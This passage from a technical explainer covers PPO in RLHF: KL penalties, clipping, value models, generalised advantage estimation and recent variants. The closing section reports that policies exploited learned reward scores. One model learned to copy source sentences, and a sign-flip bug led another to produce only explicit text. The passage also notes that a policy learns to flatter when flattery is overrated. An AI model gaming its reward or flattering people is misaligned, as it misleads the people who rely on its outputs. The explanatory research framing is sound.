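
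The three rewards add up to 1.87, the same total as if PPO had deducted the whole penalty at the end. Spreading the penalty across tokens helps with credit assignment, because a token can influence only the rewards that arrive with it or after it. Those rewards total 1.87 for the first token, 1.92 for the second and 1.90 for the third. The third token's total therefore excludes the penalty for the first token's departure from the reference model, whereas the full score counts towards all three totals.

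A known formula for the ideal policy shows how much freedom a given β allows. The policy that maximises R gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp( score(x, y) / β )

Under the optimal policy with β = 0.1, a 0.1-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e, or about 2.7, relative to the reference model. With β = 0.02, the same advantage multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148, so a small error in the reward model can change the policy a great deal. Real training does not reach this optimum, but Ziegler and colleagues could calculate it for a test task with a known reward and compare PPO's results with it.

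### Clipping and the KL penalty limit different things

Both devices keep the policy close to another model, and it is easy to take one for the other.

| | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | the policy that wrote the current batch | the reference model |
| That model changes | after every batch | never |
| Works by | removing some tokens' gradients | lowering the reward |
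| Limits | the size of one round of updates | the total drift over training |
| InstructGPT's setting | ε = 0.2 | β = 0.02 |

Clipping alone would not limit how far the policy moves over many batches. A token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 with each batch goes from 0.001 to more than 0.5 in 35 batches, and InstructGPT's training used 500. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model, but it does not stop one round of large, noisy updates from ruining the policy.

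The KL penalty in the 2017 paper measures the distance from π_old and is therefore an alternative to clipping. Schulman and colleagues adjusted its strength after each round, doubling it if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target and halving it if the divergence was below the target divided by 1.5.

### Ziegler's controller for β

Ziegler and colleagues borrowed the idea of a target but applied it to the distance from the reference model. They had found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let β vary:

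e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )
β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 8 and the measured divergence is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The clip cuts this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 8.4, β rises by 0.5%. At the maximum rate, β takes about 35 adjustments to double, so one unusual batch has little effect on it.

The controller makes runs comparable, but researchers still have to choose its target. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept β fixed and checked its value against human ratings. The best values were about 0.01 to 0.02, and ratings were poor both with no penalty and with β = 2.

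### PPO-ptx: mixing in pretraining text

The KL penalty did not solve one problem. After PPO, the InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues' remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a second term to the objective, the log-probability that the policy gives to ordinary pretraining text:

objective = E[ score − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + c · E[ log π(pretraining text) ]

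Each update adds the PPO gradient, computed on the policy's own responses, to 27.8 times the usual next-token gradient, computed on passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers used eight pretraining passages for every response, which doubled the training time.

They also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to as much as 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. The reward fell sharply, and the test scores still did not fully recover. Adding pretraining text with a coefficient of 20 or more restored the scores on the same two tests. A likely explanation is that the KL penalty applies only to the responses the policy writes during training, which answer customers' prompts. It does not directly protect abilities that those prompts rarely require, whereas pretraining text covers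 a much wider range of material. The pretraining term also seemed to keep training stable at higher learning rates. Without it, the smaller models' runs diverged at every learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

### One training iteration with four models

PPO for language models needs up to four networks in memory at once:

| Model | Changes during this stage? | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | yes | writes responses and gives the probability of each token |
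| Reference model | no | gives its own probability for the same tokens |
| Reward model | no | gives one score to each complete response |
| Value model | yes | predicts, at each prefix, the reward still to come |

With these in place, an iteration of InstructGPT's training went as follows:

1. The program draws 512 prompts. The policy writes a response to each, and the program stores the probability of every token it drew.
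2. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and returns a score. The reference model reads the same text and returns its token probabilities. The value model makes a prediction at every token.
3. The program combines the score and the KL deductions into a reward for each token.
4. It turns these rewards and the value model's predictions into an advantage for each token, using generalised advantage estimation.
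5. It splits the 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64. For each one, the policy recalculates the probabilities of the tokens, the program forms the ratios and the clipped objective, and the policy's parameters take one step. The value model takes a step too, towards more accurate predictions. With PPO-ptx, this is also where the pretraining gradient comes in.
6. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

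Every ratio in the first minibatch should be 1, so clipping has no effect there. By the eighth, the policy has taken seven steps since it wrote the responses. The main language-model implementations differ in how hard they work each batch:

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 1,024 for style, 512 for summaries | 512 | 512 |
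| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Policy updates per batch | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Responses in total | 2 million | 256,000 | 1 million |
| β | fixed, or set by the controller | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Memory is the main practical constraint. For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and reference models each had 175 billion parameters, and the reward and value models each had 6 billion. The policy and value models also needed memory for gradients and optimiser state because they were being trained. Huang and colleagues used a machine with eight H100 processors, but still had to move the reference and reward models out of the processors' memory when training a model with 6.9 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth the size of the largest InstructGPT model.

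### Details that can make or break a run

The formulas leave many implementation choices open, and these can matter as much as the formulas. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that implementation details contributed more to PPO's results than clipping. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 such details for RLHF, many of which they recovered from OpenAI's code because the published papers did not mention them.

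Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network on each training pass to reduce overfitting. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token different probabilities on two passes. The probability ratios then differ from 1 before any update, so PPO clips tokens for changes that never took place, and the KL penalty picks up random errors. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three stages of training.

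In the summarisation work, the policy always generates the same number of tokens (53 in the reproduction). The program then cuts the text at the first end token and scores what is left. A response with no end token gets the fixed score of −1, which trains the policy to finish within the limit. This can fail if the model didn't learn to produce an end token during supervised fine-tuning. Programs fill short texts up to a common length with padding tokens, and many use the end token for padding too. Because fine-tuning ignores padding, it then ignores the real end token as well, and the model rambles on. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

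Some later work followed OpenAI in initialising the value model as a copy of the reward model. A value model that started with arbitrary predictions would give the policy misleading advantages in the first updates.

Reward normalisation is more contentious. OpenAI's code for the 2019 experiments rescaled the rewards in each minibatch to a standard deviation of 1 while keeping their mean. Huang and colleagues, who treat this step as optional, trained models with and without it. The models trained with it wrote shorter summaries, and a GPT-3.5 judge preferred them less often, but the difference in preference mostly disappeared among summaries of similar length.

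The code also normalised the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady when the scale of the rewards changes. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) argue in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that normalisation does harm late in training. As a policy approaches the best it can do, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero, but normalisation scales the advantages back up. Advantages of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so small estimation errors produce full-sized updates, and a token that did slightly better than expected has its probability pushed down.

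They compared training with and without normalisation on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time. Without normalisation, the model fitted the training problems about as well and did better on the AIME 2025 competition, which was not in its training data. The rewards were verifiable and either 0 or 1. Normalisation may be more useful in RLHF, where a reward model's scores have no natural scale, but this experiment does not settle that.

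### Is the KL penalty in the wrong place?

PPO's original design had no reference model. Standard RLHF implementations calculate the KL penalty only once, when the policy generates a response, and keep it fixed over the several policy updates that follow. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) calls PPO's treatment of the penalty ad hoc and proposes KLQ, a method that builds the penalty in from the start.

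KLQ uses the token-level version of the formula for the ideal policy. If Q(s, a) is the expected reward after choosing token a, with KL deductions included, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability by an exponential:

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

Taking logarithms turns this into a formula for Q:

Q(s, a) = β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s)

Together, a policy and a value model therefore already define a prediction, Q, of how good each token is. With β = 0.1, if the policy makes a token 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, the token's predicted value is 0.1 above the average V(s). KLQ trains Q directly by reducing the squared error between Q and an estimate of the reward that followed. If a token turns out better than predicted, the update raises Q by raising the token's probability, the value prediction, or both. KLQ needs no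 separate policy objective and no clipping.

Brown and colleagues then proved that if each round of training finds the exact minimum of the error, KLQ produces the same sequence of policies as a modified PPO. The modified objective has two KL penalties, one for distance from the reference model and one for distance from the previous policy. The strength of the second is β(1 − α)/α, where α is how far each round moves the predictions towards the new estimates. This modified PPO differs from the 2017 version with a KL penalty mainly in the direction of the divergence from the previous policy, but also in how it trains the value model.

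The theorem does not describe the experiments exactly, because they took a limited number of gradient steps instead of finding exact minima and used α = 1, which makes the penalty for leaving the previous policy zero. On Reddit summaries and single replies in a dialogue, one-billion-parameter policies trained with KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards, with a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. The differences looked like noise. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, chose KLQ's responses more often at every strength of the reference-model penalty, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task. KLQ had no equivalent of advantage normalisation, which is treated as important in the software library used for the experiments, and it ran with settings that other people had tuned for PPO.

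The criticism of PPO's derivation is therefore fair, but there is little sign so far that PPO's awkward treatment of the penalty lowers its reward much. The equivalence may even help explain why PPO works as well as it does.

### Does clipping suit a large vocabulary?

A second criticism concerns the ratio itself. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with two tokens. One token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, which gives a ratio of 100, far outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that PPO allows when ε = 0.2, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. The other token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which gives a ratio of 0.81, just inside the range, although 19% of the probability has moved. In their view, clipping restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. A vocabulary of 50,000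 tokens has a long tail of rare actions that a simulated robot with a few joints lacks.

Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided logic but measures the change in probability instead of the ratio. It drops a token's gradient if the update would push the probability further from π_old and the two already differ by more than a threshold δ. Yao and colleagues show that this amounts to clipping with a range that depends on the token:

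|rₜ − 1| ≤ δ / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

With δ = 0.2, a token's probability may rise from 0.01 to 0.21, a ratio of 21, or fall from 0.99 to 0.79, so DPPO would still allow the example's drop from 0.99 to 0.80. Because no probability exceeds 1, DPPO with δ = 0.2 never blocks a change that PPO with ε = 0.2 would allow. DPPO is stricter than PPO on common tokens only if δ is smaller than ε.

Experiments support the complaint about rare tokens more directly. Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with ordinary clipping and found that most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15. When they removed both the upper and lower clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit barely sped up learning. When they removed only the lower limit, the model learned fast at first, but the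 policy's choices then became too uniform and performance dropped.

Some limit on updates is still necessary. In another test with the same small model and 1,460 problems that *Best Practice Critic Optimization* later used, methods without one eventually collapsed, even at a learning rate of about one millionth. The researchers traced the damage to at most 0.5% of updates, in which training on a bad response cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates kept training stable.

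Part of the trouble is that most systems generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. As with dropout, this makes the ratios wrong before training starts, by far the most for rare tokens. To correct for this, many open implementations recalculate the old probabilities in the training program and measure the ratio from those. In Qi, Zhou and colleagues' tests, runs that did this collapsed. DPPO stayed stable when the ratio was measured from the probabilities the generating program had used, and skipping the recalculation saved about a quarter of the training computation.

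Most of these comparisons used verifiable rewards and GRPO, a method that keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Two other results come from setups closer to the original recipe. In RLHF runs with a learned reward model, on policies of 4 and 9 billion parameters, DPPO raised the reward model's score faster than GRPO and reached a higher final score. A higher learned score does not always mean better responses, but one of the resulting models also did very well on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares responses. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* compared the two kinds of limit with a value model in place. The training reward rose and then collapsed under PPO's clipping but remained stable under DPPO's limit. This stability disappeared after a small change to how the value model's predictions entered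 the advantages.

Other researchers have changed how the limit works. PPO and DPPO cut off a token's gradient abruptly and do nothing to bring its probability back once it has passed the limit. Yao and colleagues replace the cutoff with a weight that falls steadily as the probability moves away from its old value. With δ = 0.2, the weight is 0.5 after a shift of 0.1, zero after 0.2 and −0.5 after 0.3. When the weight is negative, the gradient pulls the probability back. *TROLL* (2025) adjusts the policy's whole next-token distribution to keep its KL divergence from the old one under a limit, which preserves the gradients that clipping would discard. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but derives each token's clipping range from a limit on divergence.

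All these methods set their limits one token at a time, which is hard to justify in theory when responses are long. Qi, Zhou and colleagues adapted the classic guarantee behind trust regions to text. Under their version, an update improves the average reward by at least the amount that the simple objective predicts, minus an error term of up to 2T(T − 1)D² for rewards between −1 and 1. Here T is the maximum length of a response and D is the largest share of probability that moves at any token. For 500 tokens and D = 0.01, the error term is about 50, but the average reward cannot change by more than 2, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

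*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives tighter guarantees and enforces the limit on whole responses. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises DPPO for applying the same threshold at every position, even though changing an early token affects all later ones.

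## The case for a value model at every token

PPO uses a value model to turn a response's single score into an advantage for each token. The best argument for training a value model is that a response can go wrong at a single point.

Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time. It writes a 400-token solution that is sound for the first 300 tokens, at which point 80% of its possible continuations would reach the right answer. Token 301 completes a false claim that reduces this share to 5%, and the final answer is wrong. A method that subtracts the average reward of 0.5 from the actual reward of 0 gives every token a weight of −0.5, so it discourages even the 300 tokens that improved the policy's chances. The true advantages are +0.3 for those 300 tokens together, −0.75 for token 301, and −0.05 for the last 99 together. Over enough responses, the uniform weights would lead to the same average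 update, but exact value predictions at every token would identify token 301 as the mistake from this response alone.

A single step can sharply change a solution's chance of success. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated this chance at various points in mathematical solutions by having the policy finish them many times from each point. In one, the policy correctly derived that sin²x = 0 but then wrote that x had to be 0, although the sine is zero at every multiple of π. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992. Elsewhere, a correct counting step raised it by 0.43. The value model in that run predicted a slight rise at the false claim, so the case for a value model at every token depends on how well value models learn in practice.

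*VAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, argues that methods with a value model can reach higher performance than those without one, if researchers can train the value model well. It cites more precise credit, lower noise and better use of each sample, because a value model can apply what it learned from one response to similar prefixes in others.

A value model also needs only one response per prompt. Methods that use a group's average reward as the baseline need several. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi and colleagues used 16 per prompt for the group-based method. At that rate, 1,024 responses cover 64 prompts, while with a value model they can cover 1,024.

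### What the value model learns, and from what

The value model estimates V(s), the average reward still to come from prefix s under the current policy. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(s) is simply the probability of success. Training fits the network to the rewards that actually followed:

L_V = average over tokens of ( V(sₜ) − Gₜ )²

Here Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from token t to the end. It equals the final score minus any KL penalties from token t onward, so without a KL penalty it is the same at every token.

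Squared error makes the network predict averages. Suppose the policy reaches the same prefix ten times and succeeds three times. A prediction v has an average loss of 0.3(1 − v)² + 0.7v², which is smallest at v = 0.3.

The value model learns about quality only from the final score, which every other method also uses. Wang and colleagues point out that when the only reward comes at the end, every prefix of a response has the same observed target. If a response scores 1, the target is 1 for its opening words, for its best step and for a mistake that the policy later repaired. The predictions come to differ from prefix to prefix because many responses pass through similar prefixes and then end differently. If most solutions that contain "12 × 12 = 146" fail, the value model will predict lower scores after that claim, even in a new solution.

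The value model starts as a language model, so its pretraining may help it generalise from few examples. But it also learns the errors in the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates long replies, the value model will predict more reward for prefixes that lead to long replies. Process rewards, which come from separate judgements of individual steps, do add new feedback. Qi and colleagues made the prediction easier, without changing its target, by showing the value model the reference answer. They could do this because the value model is needed only during training, and the policy never received the answer.

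### One-step changes in the prediction

The simplest estimate of a token's advantage compares the prediction before the token with the prediction after it:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the only reward comes at the end, rₜ is zero until the last token, and δₜ is just the change in the prediction. At the last token no reward remains to predict, so δ is the final reward minus the last prediction. Take a four-token response with a final reward of 1, no KL penalty, and predictions of 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 before its four tokens:

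| Token | Prediction before | Prediction or reward after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

The second token lowered the expected reward, and the third raised it again. The four changes add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the first prediction, because the predictions in between cancel. The response did 0.5 better than expected, and the value model divides that difference among the individual tokens.

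In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues described the δs as reshaped rewards and cited a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that this kind of reshaping leaves the best policy unchanged. If the predictions are exact, a token's whole effect on the expected reward appears in its own δ rather than hundreds of steps later.

Schulman and colleagues calculated the δs with the old value model before training the new one. This order matters because a value model that had already memorised the batch would predict every reward perfectly, so all the δs would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

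### Generalised advantage estimation

A single δ relies heavily on two predictions. One can rely less on them by waiting longer before using the second. The estimate that waits k steps is the sum of k changes:

A⁽¹⁾ = δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)
A⁽²⁾ = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)
A⁽ᵏ⁾ = δₜ + … + δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

When the only reward is at the end, as *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) writes it, the k-step estimate is just V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ) until the response ends. After that, it is the actual reward minus V(sₜ). Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages the estimates for every k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ (between 0 and 1) at each step:

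Âₜ = (1 − λ) ( A⁽¹⁾ + λA⁽²⁾ + λ²A⁽³⁾ + … )

Every estimate contains δₜ, so its total weight is (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. All but the first contain δₜ₊₁, which gives it a weight of (1 − λ)(λ + λ² + …) = λ. The next change gets λ², and so on:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Others had proposed the formula before, but Schulman and colleagues analysed it more generally and made it practical for neural-network policies.

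Programs calculate the sum backwards from the last token, using Âₜ = δₜ + λÂₜ₊₁. With λ = 0.95, the third token in the example gets 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the second gets −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.26. The choice of λ changes the results a good deal:

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

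With λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token. The response succeeded and every prediction was below 1, so PPO reinforces every token, including the damaging second one. The damaging token's advantage is 0.3, while that of the token that repaired the damage is 0.7. The difference, 0.3 − 0.7, equals the damaging token's δ of −0.4. With λ = 0, the damaging token's advantage is this δ, so PPO makes the token less likely. In this example, its advantage is negative only when λ is below about 0.64, far from the usual setting.

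Setting λ = 1 reinforces a damaging token when the response succeeds, but the advantage estimate is still correct on average. If the predictions are exact, only 30% of responses succeed after the second token. With λ = 1, that token's estimate is 0.3 when the response succeeds and −0.7 when it fails, so the average is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.4. The λ = 0 estimate is always −0.4, while the λ = 1 estimate varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.46.

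### Bias against noise

Whether λ should be small depends on whether the value model's predictions are accurate. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token drawn. V(sₜ) meets this condition because the value model calculates it before the token is drawn. With λ = 1, V(sₜ) is the only prediction in the estimate, so a badly wrong value model makes the gradient noisier but leaves its average correct.

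When λ is below 1, the estimate uses what researchers call bootstrapping, in which the value model's predictions for later prefixes replace part of the actual reward. Those prefixes contain the token that PPO is evaluating, so the proof does not cover them. The predictions bias the gradient unless they are exact, in which case they have the right average. Sampling more responses does not remove this bias.

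For example, suppose the value model wrongly predicts 0.9 after the second token instead of 0.3. With λ = 0, that token gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 every time, so PPO keeps reinforcing the mistake in the response. With λ = 1, its average advantage is still −0.4. With λ = 0.95, the average is −0.37 if the predictions are right again one token later, because the correction at that next token has a weight of 0.95.

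Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) write in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the gradient, whatever λ is. Their derivation shows only that one can drop the subtracted V(sₜ) without biasing the gradient. When λ is below 1, the estimated returns still contain the value function's later predictions, so the value function has to be accurate, as Schulman and colleagues stated.

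Lowering λ can reduce noise enough to justify some bias. Suppose the value model is exact and each of 500 tokens shifts the expected reward by a random amount with the same variance. The shifts are then uncorrelated, and a shift l tokens later adds λ^(2l) times that variance to the variance of the first token's estimate. The total is 500 times the variance of a single shift with λ = 1, about 10 times with λ = 0.95 and 1 times with λ = 0.

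Even with λ = 1, a good value model reduces noise compared with a single baseline for the prompt. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the baseline is 0.5, the squared weight on a token is always 0.25. If the baseline is instead V, the exact chance of success at that token, the squared weight averages V(1 − V), which is 0.16 when V is 0.8 and about 0.05 when V is 0.05. Tokens that come after the outcome is nearly settled therefore add little noise.

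Schulman and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated robots. The best values of λ were 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a walking biped. Setting λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. When the biped had to stand up from the floor, a value function always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. These tasks differ from text generation because the robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, mostly for forward speed or the height of the head, so an estimate that covered only a short time ahead still included many real rewards.

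### How length strains the method

Language-model training inherited these values of λ. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95, and Yuan and colleagues describe it as the usual default in RLHF. But when the only reward comes at the end, it enters GAE only through the last δ, and its weight for a token n places earlier is λⁿ:

| Distance from the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
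| 10 tokens | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 47 tokens | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 tokens | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries shorter than 48 tokens, so the final score still reached the first token with a weight of about 9%. That may be one reason why 0.95 caused them no obvious trouble. *VAPO* points out that the weight is about 0.6% at 100 tokens, and at 1,000 it is practically zero. The score of a long response therefore has almost no direct effect on the advantages of its early tokens. Those advantages consist of changes in the value model's predictions, mostly over the next few dozen tokens, so information about the score has to reach the early tokens through those predictions.

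The 400-token solution shows what this means for credit. The table below assumes exact predictions that rise evenly from 0.5 to 0.8 over the first 300 tokens, drop to 0.05 at token 301 and then fall evenly to zero:

| Token | Uniform weight | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 | +0.02 | +0.001 |
| 281 (20 before the mistake) | −0.5 | −0.78 | −0.26 | +0.001 |
| 301 (the mistake) | −0.5 | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.75 |
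| 350 | −0.5 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

With λ = 1, the value model removes nearly all of the penalty from the tokens after the mistake, but not from the sound tokens before it. Those just before the mistake are penalised even more than they would be with uniform weights, and only successful responses with similar prefixes can offset this. Removing the penalty from the early tokens using this response alone requires λ below 1, but errors in the value model's predictions then cause bias, which they do not at λ = 1.

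Late drops in the prediction do the most harm in long responses. Suppose the prediction stays at 0.8 for 50 tokens after the mistake and then drops to 0.05. With λ = 0.95, the mistake gets a penalty of about 0.06, while the harmless token where the prediction drops gets more than 0.75. If the prediction does not drop until the end of the response, the penalty on the mistake shrinks to 0.005. This is a realistic worry, because *SPPO* (2026) describes a value model whose predictions separated right from wrong solutions only near the end of each solution.

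The same decay can affect the value model's training. Many implementations replace the target Gₜ with Âₜ + V(sₜ), where both terms use the old predictions. With λ = 1, the sum equals the reward that followed. With λ = 0.95, the target for an early token in a long response comes almost entirely from the old value model's predictions at later tokens. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference. For long reasoning, Yuan and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for the value model's targets, even if the policy's advantages use a lower λ.

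Another way to counter the decay is to raise λ with the response length L. *VAPO* sets λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for the policy, which keeps the final reward's weight at the first token near e^(−1/α). With α = 0.4, which Qi and colleagues chose, the weight is about 0.08 for any long response. According to *SPPO*, the standard choice for reasoning tasks with a single final reward is λ = 1. The reward then reaches every token in full, and the value model serves only as a baseline.

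### Why a reward model cannot do the job

A value model has the same architecture as a standard reward model, but the two networks predict different things.

| | Reward model | Value model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | a prompt and a complete response | a prompt and the part written so far |
| Predicts | which responses people prefer | the reward still to come under the current policy |
| Learns from | human comparisons | rewards for the policy's own responses |
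| During PPO | normally stays fixed | changes with the policy |

A finished proof deserves the same score whichever policy wrote it, but the value of a half-finished proof depends on the policy that will complete it. The value might be 0.2 for a weak policy, which completes the proof correctly 20% of the time, and 0.9 for a strong one. If training turns the weak policy into the strong one and the value model still predicts 0.2, then with λ = 1 the average squared weight on the next token's gradient is 0.58, compared with 0.09 for an up-to-date prediction. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, but it is much noisier. With λ below 1, an outdated prediction can also bias it.

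Even a model that is generally good at judging text needs information about the policy whose success it has to predict. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Bringing Value Models Back* that even GPT-5 was a poor value model when it lacked enough of this information.

Reward models are sometimes retrained during PPO too. In one version of their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times on fresh human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, because these had moved away from the responses the reward model had learned from. The quality the reward model was meant to measure had not changed, whereas the correct value of a prefix changes whenever the policy does.

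Errors in the reward model and the value model also have different consequences. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, the policy learns to flatter. Shan and colleagues argue that value models are resistant to this kind of exploitation because a baseline leaves the expected objective unchanged. This is strictly true only if λ = 1 or the value model's predictions are exact, but even a biased value model only affects how the policy learns to maximise the reward and does not change the reward itself.

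### How the founding systems built it

The early OpenAI projects had to decide whether the policy and the value model should share a network. Sharing saves memory, and Schulman and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that it might speed up learning, because both tasks could use the same features of the input. The 2017 PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues gives a combined objective for this case:

L = L_clip − c₁ (V(sₜ) − target)² + c₂ S

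S is a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, and c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two extra terms. Both tasks then change the same parameters, so large errors in the first value predictions can damage abilities that the language policy has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

Ziegler and colleagues had used a shared policy and value network for text. Stiennon and colleagues compared that design with two separate networks and found that separation clearly led to higher reward. They explained that it stops value updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training. Separation also let them initialise the value model from the reward model's weights, and this better starting point may account for some of the gain. The comparison measured reward-model scores, not human preferences. Their separate value model was as large as the policy, so it required more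 memory and doubled the number of parameters in training.

The reward model is a natural starting point for a value model because its output at the end of a response is the score that the value model must learn to predict. However, Yuan and colleagues found that a reward model tends to give lower scores to less complete responses. A value model that starts as a copy therefore predicts too little reward for early prefixes, and its predictions rise as the text nears its end, regardless of content.

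This rise makes most of the δs positive. Each advantage is a sum of the δs that follow it, so the earliest tokens get the largest undeserved bonus. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, the policy then wrote much shorter solutions and its accuracy fell. They corrected the value model's starting point by training it on responses from a fixed policy before PPO began. Their solutions were long and their rewards came from a rule that checked the answer, so the effect may have been weaker for OpenAI's short summaries.

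InstructGPT kept the policy and value networks separate and still initialised the value model from the reward model, but it no longer matched the value model's size to the policy's. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with a 6-billion-parameter value model. Using a single size made the policies easier to compare, greatly reduced computation, and avoided starting any value model from the less stable 175-billion-parameter reward model. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. But OpenAI reported no test that varied only the value model's size, so it is unclear whether a larger one would have assigned credit better. For the largest policy, the value model had to predict the success of a network 29 times its size, while adding only about 3% to the number of parameters being trained.

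## What optimising a learned score did to responses

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI published three sets of experiments that used PPO to train language models against a reward model and had people judge the results. People usually preferred the trained models' responses, often by wide margins. The experiments also showed that a policy learns whatever the reward model scores highly, which was copied sentences in one case and barely readable slang in another.

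### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

Training for style needed little data. Ziegler and colleagues got their win rates of 86 to 88% with 5,000 human choices, and labellers liked the results about equally when the researchers used 20,000. They also trained a model against a classifier that distinguished positive from negative product reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, so the learned score reflected something about cheerful prose that the ready-made classifier did not. For each comparison, three labellers judged continuations of 1,024 book excerpts, and the majority decided.

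Trained on 60,000 human choices, the summarisation model mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but they somewhat preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

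Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the copying model's were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. For a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and checking for copied text is quick. The labelling needed fixing, because PPO had raised the score that the labellers' choices implied and another algorithm would probably have learned to copy too.

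One accident showed how thoroughly a policy can follow a score. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations with the lowest scores. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was not sexual. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line.

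### Summaries that beat the originals

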